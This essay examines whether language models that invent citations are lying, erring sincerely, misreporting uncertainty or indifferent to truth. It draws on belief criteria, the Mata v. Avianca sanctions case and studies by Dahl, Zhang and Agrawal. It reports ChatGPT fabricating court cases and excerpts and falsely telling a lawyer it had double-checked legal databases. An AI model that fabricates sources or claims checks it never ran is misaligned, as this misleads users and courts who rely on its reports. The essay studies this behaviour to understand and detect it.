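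Uniformity means the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. A probe trained on computer science papers should also work on court cases. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard for us to read.

Use means that the model relies on the representation when deciding what to write. They imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its choice. With citations, researchers could push the representation of a real case towards nonexistence and see whether the model stops citing it.

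Use is the most important of the four criteria for sincerity, but also the hardest to interpret. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs help both honest speakers and deceivers. A model might also use a representation of whether a work exists to answer questions, but not to write bibliographies. We could then reasonably say that the model has a belief about whether the work exists but doesn't use it when writing citations.

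False beliefs are also hard to detect because researchers have to validate a method on examples where they expect the model's beliefs to be true before they apply it to invented citations. If a probe classifies an invented case as real, the model may sincerely believe the case exists, or the probe may be wrong.

### Disbelief and the absence of belief

Someone can lack the belief that a work exists without believing that it doesn't. A lawyer who hears an unfamiliar case name usually has no view about whether the case is real. If she then searches every reporter and finds nothing, she believes that it isn't. Citing the case would be reckless before the search and a lie after it.

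Some definitions of lying ignore the difference between believing a statement false and merely not believing it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* counts anyone who asserts something she does not believe to be true as having lied. By that standard, guesses and statements made without regard for their truth are lies. The word "lie" is more useful when reserved for statements that the speaker believes false and wants others to accept as true. Otherwise, evidence that a model had no belief about whether a cited work exists would be enough to count its citation as deception.

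Researchers can try to test whether a model has a belief about a paper's existence by asking about the same title in opposite ways. A model that believes the paper does not exist should answer "no" to "Does this paper exist?" and "yes" to "Is this paper invented?" A model without a view might answer "yes" to both because it tends to agree.

### A citation at credence 0.3

Belief also comes in degrees. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 that a paper with a certain title exists, and cites it without hedging. If the model's credences are well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 titles to which it gives that credence are real.

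If a model has a credence of 0.3 that a paper exists and cites it without qualification, it misreports its uncertainty, because such a citation implies a credence close to 1. This isn't a sincere error, since the model's credence is higher that the paper doesn't exist. It isn't clearly a lie either, because a credence of 0.7 that the paper doesn't exist is a suspicion, which most people would not call a settled belief.

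The Brier score, a standard way to reward forecasts, makes the size of this misreport explicit. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a speaker who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. With a real credence of 0.3, the expected payment for announcing x is

0.3 × [1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.7 × [1 − x²].

The expected reward is highest at x = 0.3, where it equals 0.79. Announcing 0, which amounts to denying that the paper exists, gives 0.70, and announcing 1, which amounts to citing it without a hedge, gives 0.30. So a speaker with this reward would state her uncertainty, and would rather deny that the paper exists than cite it without a hedge. Models face different rewards and may do better by sounding sure.

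Where misreported uncertainty turns into a lie or a sincere error depends on how much credence a belief requires. If we set the bar at 0.9, then:

- At a credence of 0.9 or more, the model believes that the paper exists, and a false citation is a sincere error.
- Between 0.1 and 0.9, it has no settled belief either way, and an unhedged citation misreports its uncertainty.
- At 0.1 or less, it believes that the paper does not exist. Citing it is a lie if the model does so to make the reader accept it as real.

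The threshold for belief is a convention. If it is set at 0.7, a model with a credence of 0.3 that a cited work exists just qualifies as disbelieving in it, because its credence that the work doesn't exist is 0.7, and the citation could be a lie. But no reasonable threshold counts a credence of 0.3 as belief, so the citation isn't a sincere error. Purpose also matters, because a novelist can have a character cite a paper the novelist knows isn't real without anyone lying.

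A model can sincerely cite every work in a long reference list and still admit that "some of these may not exist." If it has a credence of 0.9 in each of eight references, and they are independent, the chance that all eight exist is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The model could then believe that each work exists and also think that at least one probably does not.

A model's credence that a paper exists is different from the probability that it will write the paper's title. A model that knows a hundred equally suitable papers might cite each of them 1% of the time while being almost certain that they all exist. An invented title could also be the most likely next text even when the model has little confidence that the paper is real.

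### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results when researchers question a model about a work it invented, examine its activations, read its reasoning or change its incentives. Researchers should ask the questions in a new session, because a model reads its own earlier citation as part of the conversation and may treat it as evidence that the work exists.

Hicks and colleagues' category of soft bullshit includes every false statement by a system without beliefs, so indifference and the absence of belief would often predict the same things. To separate them, indifference in the table means that a model has information about whether works exist but does not use it when citing. The table also includes misreported uncertainty, in which a model is unsure whether a work exists but misstates how sure it is.

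Most of the accounts predict that a model asked who wrote an invented work will give different answers in different sessions. Even a model that was lying would have to make up the authors again each time, because it has no memory of the last session. Varied answers would therefore rule out very little, though stable answers would be evidence that the model had learned a false reference.

Internal measurements are better at separating sincere error from lying than at separating lying from indifference. Shi and colleagues note that models may encode correct answers even when their false outputs are only a side effect of training. They expect a strategic deceiver to also represent the reader's beliefs and the value of misleading the reader. A probe that only sorts real works from invented ones can't detect those additional representations.

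Reasoning traces, the text that models such as OpenAI's o1 write before answering, could reveal a plan to deceive. But a deceptive model might leave the plan out, and we would also expect a sincere or indifferent model to write a trace without doubts.

The incentive in the table is a penalty for invented citations. In a selective drop, the model cuts invented references but keeps real ones, which requires some information about which references are real. A model that had been guessing or ignoring that information could also improve, so a selective drop can't distinguish lying from these other causes. A sharper test for lying would vary what the model gains from being believed, for instance by telling it that a clerk will or won't look up every case. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar criterion, that across slightly different circumstances a lie depends closely on what benefits the speaker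 and hardly at all on the facts.

Within each column, accounts with the same letter predict the same result.

| Account | Direct query: does the work exist? | Indirect query: who wrote it? | Internal measurement | Reasoning trace | Penalty for invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Yes (a) | Same authors if learned with the title; otherwise varied (a) | Invented works look real | No doubt about existence (a) | No selective drop (a) |
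| Lie | Yes while deception pays (a) | Varied (a) | Invented works look unreal (b), and the model represents misleading the reader | Plan to invent a work, or no doubt if the model hides the plan (a) | Selective drop (b) |
| Misreported uncertainty | Mixture of yes and no | Varied (a) | Intermediate confidence | Doubt that the answer leaves out | Selective drop (b) or more hedging |
| Indifferent assertion | No, if the question makes the model use its information | Varied (a) | Invented works look unreal (b), but altering this signal does not change citing | No doubt about existence (a) | Selective drop (b), if the model starts using its information |
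| Role play | Depends on the character | Varied (a) when improvising | Signal may change with the character | Whatever suits the character | Selective drop (b), if the model plays a more careful character and has the information |
| No belief | Changes with the wording | Varied (a) | No signal that meets all four criteria | Doubts unrelated to existence | No selective drop (a) |

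## Asking the model directly: court records and legal experiments

The simplest way to find out whether a model believes a work exists is to ask it. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked ChatGPT in 2023, and the court record includes his questions and its answers. Researchers have since asked several models the same question about thousands of court cases.

### The requests that produced *Varghese*

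Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers only two years to sue. Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused ("tolled") that deadline. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

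Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy". Castel (2023) recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that ChatGPT described the law in general terms, agreed with the argument and cited no cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up decisions to fit. According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that Schwartz's lawyers filed, ChatGPT began its first list by stating that "several U.S. court cases" supported the point. It then named three, with summaries and long, favourable quotations.

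Schwartz used the invented cases in a filing of 1 March 2023. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and in April Castel ordered copies. Schwartz found two of the decisions in his firm's database and went back to ChatGPT for six others, including *Varghese*. When he asked to see an opinion, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and supplied a "brief excerpt". It also wrote an excerpt from *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a supposed appeals court decision that had come up only because the invented text of *Varghese* cited it. A real Supreme Court case from 1996 has the same name but addresses a different question.

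The text of *Varghese* contradicts itself. It begins as Susan Varghese's suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes type without explanation, and the text stops before reaching a conclusion. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

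These contradictions suggest that ChatGPT had no stable account of the case and was improvising. Someone who believed a case existed but had forgotten its contents wouldn't normally write out part of the judgment and call it an excerpt. So even if the citation was a sincere error, that wouldn't explain the excerpt.

### Asking whether the case was real

On 4 May, Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to explain six apparently bogus decisions. By his later account, Schwartz then asked ChatGPT "is varghese a real case". Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the Legal System* (2023) reproduces the exchange from his screenshots. ChatGPT answered yes and gave the full citation. When Schwartz asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for earlier "confusion" and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found the case did exist and was available on the main commercial legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then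 asked whether the other cases it had provided were fake, and it answered no.

Schwartz gave two versions of when he asked ChatGPT about the case. In *Affidavit* (2023), written in May, he states that ChatGPT "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he relied on the assurance. In a June declaration, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he says he asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that the case was not real. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith and fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000.

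No matter when he asked, the conversation almost certainly already contained the case. His question gave only the name "varghese", yet the reply included the same volume and page number as his court filing. ChatGPT would have been very unlikely to produce those numbers again in a new chat.

A general habit of answering yes can't explain all of these answers, because ChatGPT answered yes when Schwartz asked if one case was real and no when he asked if the others were fake. A model would answer this way if it believed the cases existed, but also if it was lying, staying consistent with the earlier conversation, or giving a lawyer the answer he would probably like to hear. The two answers are also not independent, since the first "yes" was already in the conversation when ChatGPT answered the later question.

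ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked is more revealing than its "yes" because, as Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, it had no means of checking anything. Willison explains that people who are asked if they are sure often reply that they have double-checked, and the model continued the conversation in the usual way. A false memory of *Varghese* might explain the "yes", but it would not explain a report of a search that never took place. The claim fits role play or indifference to the truth better than sincere error.

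The reference to Westlaw and LexisNexis is some evidence against a calculated lie, since a careful liar would not send a lawyer to the databases where he could most easily expose it. Maulsby and colleagues made a similar argument in defence of Schwartz, writing that any lawyer would have known that such a fraud "would be quickly uncovered", but they accused ChatGPT of continuing to "lie to him". In his declaration of the same day, Schwartz concluded that it was answering "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. The chat record can't show which description is right.

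Castel could find that Schwartz had acted in bad faith without finding that he had known the cases were fake. The doctrine of conscious avoidance requires only that a person was aware of a high probability that something was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept quiet about this. A similar finding about ChatGPT would need evidence that it assigned a high probability to the case being invented, and its answers to Schwartz provide none.

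### Real cases and the habit of saying yes

A single "yes" about an invented case is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model answers yes in general. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) provide part of that baseline in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts). They put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, from whether a case was real to what its central holding was. They ran more than 800,000 queries in all.

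Across the nine tasks that could be checked against legal records, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date. The existence question is still instructive because of how the models got it right.

Every case in the main existence test was real, so the correct answer was always yes. The table compares error rates on this test with error rates on a question about who wrote the court's opinion, using prompts without worked examples.

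| Model | Is it real? Supreme Court | Is it real? Appeals courts | Is it real? District courts | Who wrote it? Supreme Court | Who wrote it? Appeals courts | Who wrote it? District courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4% | 23.7% | 17.4% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 79.6% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 81.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 88.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |

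GPT-3.5 seems to recognise nearly every case, including thousands of obscure ones, but it usually gets the author wrong. Both are possible, since recognising a name is easier than recalling a detail, but the results by court suggest that the models weren't answering from recognition. If they were, they should have done best on famous cases. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were slightly more likely to accept a district court case than a Supreme Court case, although the models knew much more about the Supreme Court across the other tasks.

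Dahl and colleagues attribute the good scores partly to a tendency to answer "yes" about any case, which they confirmed by also asking about invented cases. Not every model had this tendency. With a few example questions and answers in the prompt, Llama 2 got the existence question wrong for all 15,000 real cases. Without the examples, it got between 16% and 30% wrong. If a few examples can change most of a model's answers from yes to no, the answers are very weak evidence of what it believes.

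Some arithmetic shows how little a "yes" can be worth. GPT-3.5 accepted about 99.7% of real appeals court cases. Suppose that it would also accept 95% of invented ones (a made-up figure, for illustration), and that a lawyer thinks a case is equally likely to be real or invented. After a "yes", the probability that the case is real is

0.997 / (0.997 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The answer has barely moved the lawyer's estimate. A "no" would be much more informative, because the model almost never rejects a real case:

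0.003 / (0.003 + 0.05) ≈ 0.06.

A model that says nearly every case is real may still have some information about which ones are, and its rare denials could reveal it. A denial from GPT-4 would be weaker evidence that a case is fake, since GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of real cases.

### Questions that take the case for granted

Schwartz's request to see the *Varghese* opinion implied that the opinion existed. To answer correctly, ChatGPT would have had to notice that it didn't know the case and also reject that premise.

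Dahl and colleagues tested this ability with two kinds of misleading question. One asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. The other asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled. They counted any answer that failed to challenge the premise as a hallucination. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and it accepted the false overruling 53% of the time. PaLM 2 accepted the false overruling in all 1,000 cases.

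Llama 2 accepted the false premises less than 3% of the time, but it often rejected them for a bad reason. When asked about a dissent that a judge never wrote, it frequently answered that the case or the judge did not exist, though both were real. Dahl and colleagues still counted these answers as successful rejections, so a high rejection rate is not good evidence that a model knows a premise is false.

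These questions concerned real cases with one false detail, so they don't directly measure how models respond to invented cases. In February 2025, the lawyer Craig Ball asked ChatGPT about eight nonexistent cases. eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that ChatGPT kept treating every one as real. When asked about a supposed suit by Wyoming against the US Department of Energy, it wrote that the court appeared to have "denied portions of Wyoming's challenge" and that the exact text was "difficult to locate".

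That reply is more cautious than the one Schwartz received. It is tentative about what the court decided and includes a note about trouble finding the text, but it presents the case as real. A human researcher who couldn't find the text of a decision would start to wonder whether the decision existed. The hedging might mean that ChatGPT had low confidence in the details and never considered whether the case existed. It might also be the usual style of a summary written from incomplete sources. Eight questions to one chatbot aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that the problem continued after the models of 2023.

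### Repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A model's yes may reflect near certainty or only a guess. Dahl and colleagues tried to measure confidence without asking the models to state it. For each question, they recorded the model's answer at temperature 0, drew ten more answers at temperature 1, and used the share of those ten that agreed with the first answer as the model's confidence.

They then compared this number with how often the model was right, using the expected calibration error:

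ECE = E[ |X − E[Y | X]| ].

Here X is the model's confidence, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, those answers have a calibration error of 0.2. The overall error is the average of these gaps, so 0 means perfect calibration.

Pooled over the tasks with checkable answers, the calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 gave more correct answers than the others, but compared with PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, the consistency of its answers was a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

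Repeated answers can agree because a model defaults to one name, as well as because it has learned the fact. When the models couldn't identify who had written a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean. Ten answers of "Justice Story" to the same question would count as complete confidence, even if the model gives that name for half the opinions it can't identify.

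The existence question shows the same weakness in an extreme form. GPT-3.5 had a calibration error below 0.01 when the prompt contained no examples, but a program that always printed "yes" would have done even better, with an error of 0, because it would always agree with itself and every case in the test was real. Llama 2, with examples in the prompt, had an error above 0.99 because it was almost perfectly consistent and wrong every time. Consistent answers to a yes-or-no question about existence therefore can't establish belief.

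Dahl and colleagues did not assume that consistent answers were correct. They asked five open questions, such as what a case had held, collected two answers to each, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, but answers that agree can both be wrong, so the method gives a minimum error rate. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding in 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases and 83 of 100 appeals court cases. All of these cases exist, so a model can contradict itself about what a real case says.

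### Asking again in a new conversation

A new conversation does not include the model's earlier claims. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference this makes for false statements in general. The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

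ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) began its answers with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time, with the explanation coming afterwards. Their average accuracies were 40% and 17%, and they backed up every wrong answer with a false explanation. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims and asked the same model about them in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately where Hale went to college, it answered Bowdoin College. They call it "snowballing" when an early mistake leads the model to make others that it would not otherwise make.

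They attribute this to the model staying consistent with the "yes" it has already written. Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped a great deal. Both then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates were at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of the remaining wrong answers again contained false claims that the models could reject when asked about them separately. Raising the temperature made little difference.

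Something similar may have happened in *Mata*. Once ChatGPT had written that several court cases supported Schwartz's argument and that it would give examples, it had to name some to be consistent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that snowballing also occurs in open-ended writing, but they did not test citations.

Their result may not carry over to citations, because checking a claim in their experiments was often much easier than answering the original question. Deciding whether 10,733 is prime takes many steps, while testing whether it is divisible by 3 takes one. The model has to rely on memory to tell whether *Varghese* exists, and a new conversation doesn't add to that memory. The senator questions are closer to citations, since GPT-4 had the right fact about Hale and failed to use it. But Hale was a real person with a known education, whereas an invented case gives the model no fact to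 recall. It would have to infer from this absence that the case probably doesn't exist.

The test was also one-sided because the extracted claims were false. A model could have scored 100% by rejecting them all, as it could on Dahl and colleagues' existence question by accepting everything. Researchers need a model's answers to both true and false claims to show that it can tell them apart.

On 27 May 2023, Willison gave ChatGPT the full citation for *Varghese* and asked for a complete summary. GPT-3.5 sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes said it couldn't find any information about the case, whereas Schwartz got an excerpt each time. Schwartz's earlier conversation with ChatGPT could explain the difference, but Willison notes that changes to ChatGPT between early 2023 and late May could too. The mixed replies suggest that GPT-3.5 had no firm view of the case that every prompt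 would bring out.

A denial in a new conversation doesn't show that the original citation was a lie, either, because a model that produced the citation without regard to whether the work existed would be expected to give the same answer. Similarly, GPT-4 gave a false factorisation of 9,677 even though it could recognise that 13 is not a factor, but nothing suggests that it consulted this information and then decided to mislead the user.

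The user's question can also influence the answer in a new conversation. Including a case name, volume and page number suggests that the case is real, because people rarely ask about cases that don't exist. A fair test would mix invented works with equally obscure real ones, ask about each in a separate conversation, and vary whether "yes" means that the work exists. If the model rejected its own inventions much more often than the real works, sincere error would be a poor explanation for most of the inventions. If it accepted both equally often, that could mean either that it sincerely believed the invented works existed or that it tended to say yes. Agrawal and colleagues compared real and invented paper titles in this way, and also asked who wrote the papers.

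## Asking indirectly: questions about authors and repeated answers

If a model says "yes" to nearly every question about existence, we learn very little from a "yes". Asking who wrote a work avoids this problem, because no single answer fits every title. Agrawal and colleagues built a test around such questions. A model should name the same people in every new conversation if it has learned who wrote a paper, and different people each time if it is making up the names.

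Agrawal and colleagues borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say yes when asked whether a suspect was holding a gun in his right hand, but if each has to describe what he was holding, their descriptions are unlikely to match unless they both saw it. Similarly, the researchers expected that a model would often repeat "yes" about an invented paper but seldom repeat the same list of authors.

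The test compares several answers from one model, whereas detectives compare the accounts of different witnesses, some of whom may be lying. The model's answers differ only because the system picks each token partly by chance, so disagreement among them is a sign that the model is making up the answer, with or without any intent to deceive.

### How the test worked

Agrawal and colleagues randomly picked 200 of the 543 topics in a classification of computing by the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists. They asked each model to list five "existing references" per topic, giving only the titles, which produced 1,000 titles per model. The first version of the study, from May 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A revised version, published in 2024, added three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

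Agrawal and colleagues ran the request again if a model did not list five titles, so a model that could recall only three suitable papers could not stop at three. This was a sensible way to collect titles, but it means the test can't show whether a model would have left out the doubtful ones.

They then labelled each title as real or invented using the quoted web search described earlier, run on Bing. The labels closely matched the judgments of four experts but contain some mistakes. They labelled "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" as real, apparently because Bing returned a news headline with similar words. They labelled "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as invented because Bing returned nothing, although they found an exact match for the title by hand.

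For the direct queries, they used three wordings:

- The plainest version simply asked whether the reference existed.
- Another version added that a language model had generated the reference. Without this context, a model may presume that any title a user mentions is real.
- The longest version also showed the other titles from the same list for comparison.

They collected ten answers to each wording at temperature 1, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes".

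For the indirect query, they asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work. They then gave the same model each pair of answers and asked how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. They had first tried comparing the names with ordinary text-matching software, but it was inaccurate. If o₁₂ is the overlap between the first and second answers, and so on, the score is

s = (o₁₂ + o₁₃ + o₂₃) / 3.

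The table gives two examples. The answers about communication complexity come from the paper, which uses this title to illustrate the method. The answers about the networking textbook are hypothetical and show what happens when a model leaves out an author.

| | "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" | "Computer Networks: A Systems Approach" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein | Larry Peterson, Bruce Davie |
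| Answer 2 | Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai | Larry Peterson, Bruce Davie |
| Answer 3 | Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff | Larry Peterson |
| Overlaps | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0.67 |

The survey's three author lists have no name in common, so the test would treat the title as probably invented. The textbook is real, and GPT-4's actual answers about it scored 1. If two answers agree completely and the third shares no names with them, the score is 0.33.

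Models sometimes replied that they could not find the reference, and the researchers scored these replies as 0 too. That makes sense for detecting fabrications, but it hides a difference relevant to belief: these replies signal some doubt about the paper, whereas naming three different teams signals none.

### Fabrication rates and detection

All six models often invented titles, even though they were asked for existing references. The table lists the share of invented titles and the single method that best separated them from real ones.

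| Model | Invented titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct and indirect about equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, but poor |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect, but poor |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, but poor |

For GPT-4, the author question had an AUC of 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked better than either method alone for every model, which suggests that the two methods' errors only partly overlap.

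According to Agrawal and colleagues, most of the direct queries were "of little value" for ChatGPT, but its answers about authors helped separate real titles from invented ones. So ChatGPT had learned something relevant about these works that had little effect on whether it said they existed. This is odd if its answers about existence reported what it believed. The finding fits the results on court cases, where the same family of models accepted almost every real case, however obscure.

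GPT-4's direct answers are better evidence about sincerity. A general habit of saying yes doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on whether real titles score higher than invented ones. If GPT-4 had said "yes" ten times out of ten for every real title and nine times out of ten for every invented one, the AUC would be a perfect 1. So an AUC of 0.887 doesn't show that GPT-4 usually denied that its inventions existed. But a model equally sure of every title it cited would have an AUC of around 0.5, so GPT-4 can't have been equally sure of them all, at least when asked afterwards.

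The paper also lists the author-question scores for 30 random titles of each kind from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table counts them.

| Titles | Score 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

From these counts and the fabrication rates, we can estimate how likely a title is to be invented if it scores 0. For GPT-4 the probability is

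(0.468 × 26/30) / (0.468 × 26/30 + 0.532 × 2/30) ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation for ChatGPT gives about 0.81. A user could also keep only the titles that score 1. For GPT-4, this would reduce the share of invented titles from 47% to about 4%, but it would discard more than a third of the real ones. These estimates are rough. The 4% depends on a single invented title out of 30, so the true figure could easily be several times higher.

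The test may also measure how well known a work is rather than whether it exists. Many of GPT-4's real titles were standard textbooks, such as "Database System Concepts" and "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning", and these scored 1. "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" is real but much more specialised, and it scored 0. If the researchers had compared GPT-4's invented titles only with real papers as obscure as that one, the scores would probably have separated the two groups less well.

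The problem would be worse for court decisions. Dahl and colleagues found that models did poorly when asked who wrote a court's opinion, and that they generally made more mistakes about cases from lower courts. An author test would therefore probably flag many real cases as fake.

### When the test gets it wrong

A model can give consistent answers about who wrote an invented work if the title resembles that of a famous one. GPT-4 made up the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, when asked three times who wrote it, answered Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Similarly, two of three answers about the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

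Such cases are among the best candidates for sincere error. GPT-4 may have been recalling the real textbook and adding words to its title, much as a person might. If so, any belief that the book existed was roughly correct, and only the title was wrong. But Hillier and Lieberman are also a good guess for any title that begins "Introduction to Operations Research", so GPT-4 could have given these answers consistently without treating the work as real.

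A few invented titles got fairly consistent answers even though they didn't resemble any famous work. "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, although the researchers found no real title close to it. They suggest that a model sometimes keeps naming a likely author for the subject. That would make the author question less useful in small fields, where one or two names dominate.

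The test also fails in the other direction, when a model can produce the title of a real work but not its authors. This can happen because a model can partly reconstruct a title from the work's topic but has to memorise the authors. ChatGPT scored 0 on eight of the 30 real titles, including "Handbook of Imaging Materials" and "Advanced Logic Synthesis".

When Chen and colleagues requested five references at a time, as in the author test, the models they tested got between 22% and 57% of titles right but only 8% to 20% of author lists. Asking who wrote a work is therefore a strict test, which few invented works will pass but many real ones will fail.

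The question about authors doesn't suit every work. The titles that ChatGPT listed include the web accessibility guidelines, an internet protocol and a volume of conference proceedings, which scored 0.61, 0.5 and 0.25. Standards often come from committees, and proceedings have editors, so it isn't clear whom the model should name. Agrawal and colleagues also cut off each answer at 100 characters, which would have removed most of a long author list.

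They suggest adding questions about the year or the venue. Models seem to recall these details more easily, but there are fewer plausible answers, so guesses agree more often. If a model guesses evenly among five recent years, two of its answers will match 20% of the time. A paper that appeared in several versions can also have several correct answers.

### Does the model know that the work is invented?

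Agrawal and colleagues conclude from these results that a model "can be said to 'know' when it is hallucinating references". They reason that if a model cites a work, it should have information about the work's authors and contents. If its answers about the authors keep changing, it probably lacks this information and never saw the work in training.

This is good evidence that the model has no stable memory of who wrote the work, but it doesn't follow that the model represents the work as unreal. A scholar can clearly remember reading a paper without remembering who wrote it, and her forgetting doesn't show that she knows the paper is fake.

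The difference matters when we turn repeated answers into a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher 40 times and other directors the other 60, researchers would credit it with only about 40% confidence in Fincher. But these answers don't suggest any doubt that *Fight Club* exists.

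An invented paper works the same way. A model's credence that a certain team wrote a paper is its credence that the paper exists, multiplied by its credence that this team wrote it if it does exist. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that a paper exists but finds 20 teams equally plausible as its authors. Its credence in each team is then

0.95 × 1/20 = 0.0475.

If the model picks a team at random each time and the teams share no members, two answers will agree only one time in 20. The average score will be about 0.05, even though the model is nearly certain that the paper exists. A model with no view on whether the paper exists could score 1 by always guessing Hillier and Lieberman. The author score therefore doesn't measure how strongly a model believes that a work exists.

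Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences at all. Even if models do have them, they argue, there is a distinct possibility that current techniques generally get them wrong.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a model as having a belief only if it answers several related questions consistently. By this standard, a model that names three different teams has no belief about who wrote the cited paper. Testing whether it believes the paper exists requires a separate set of questions.

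The forgetful scholar is not a perfect comparison either, because people who have forgotten an author usually say so, while the models in this test often gave a complete list of names. The prompt partly explains this, since it instructed them to list only the authors and say nothing about the reference. But models still sometimes replied that they couldn't find the work. Even if a model sincerely believed that the paper existed, it is hard to see its answer about the authors as sincere when it gives different names each time.

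### Whether the model could have used what it had

The best reply to the forgetful-scholar objection is that forgetting the authors is evidence that the paper doesn't exist. When GPT-4's answers about who wrote a title had no names in common, the title was invented about nine times out of ten. A careful scholar who remembered only a title, and knew her memory was this unreliable, would look the paper up before citing it. GPT-4 cited the works even though it could produce evidence that should have lowered its confidence in them.

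Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that fabrication is partly a fault of generation, the step in which the system turns what the model has learned into text. They reason that a model that can detect its own fabrications without outside help already contains enough information to make fewer of them. In the 2023 version of their paper, they suggested that fabrication "may be more a generation issue" than a problem of training. In the later version, they say more cautiously that it is "not entirely a problem of training", and leave open whether changes to training are also necessary.

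This inference is reasonable for GPT-4 but easy to overstate. The evidence came from comparing separate sessions, and no single session contains that comparison. Checking one title takes three author questions and three comparisons, so checking five titles takes 30 more calls to the model. The researchers call their methods "impractically expensive".

A single session arguably does contain a trace of the same information. If a model has no stable memory of the authors, its probabilities for the first author's name should be spread over many people each time it answers. But the test can't establish whether anything in the model responds to that spread when it writes a citation.

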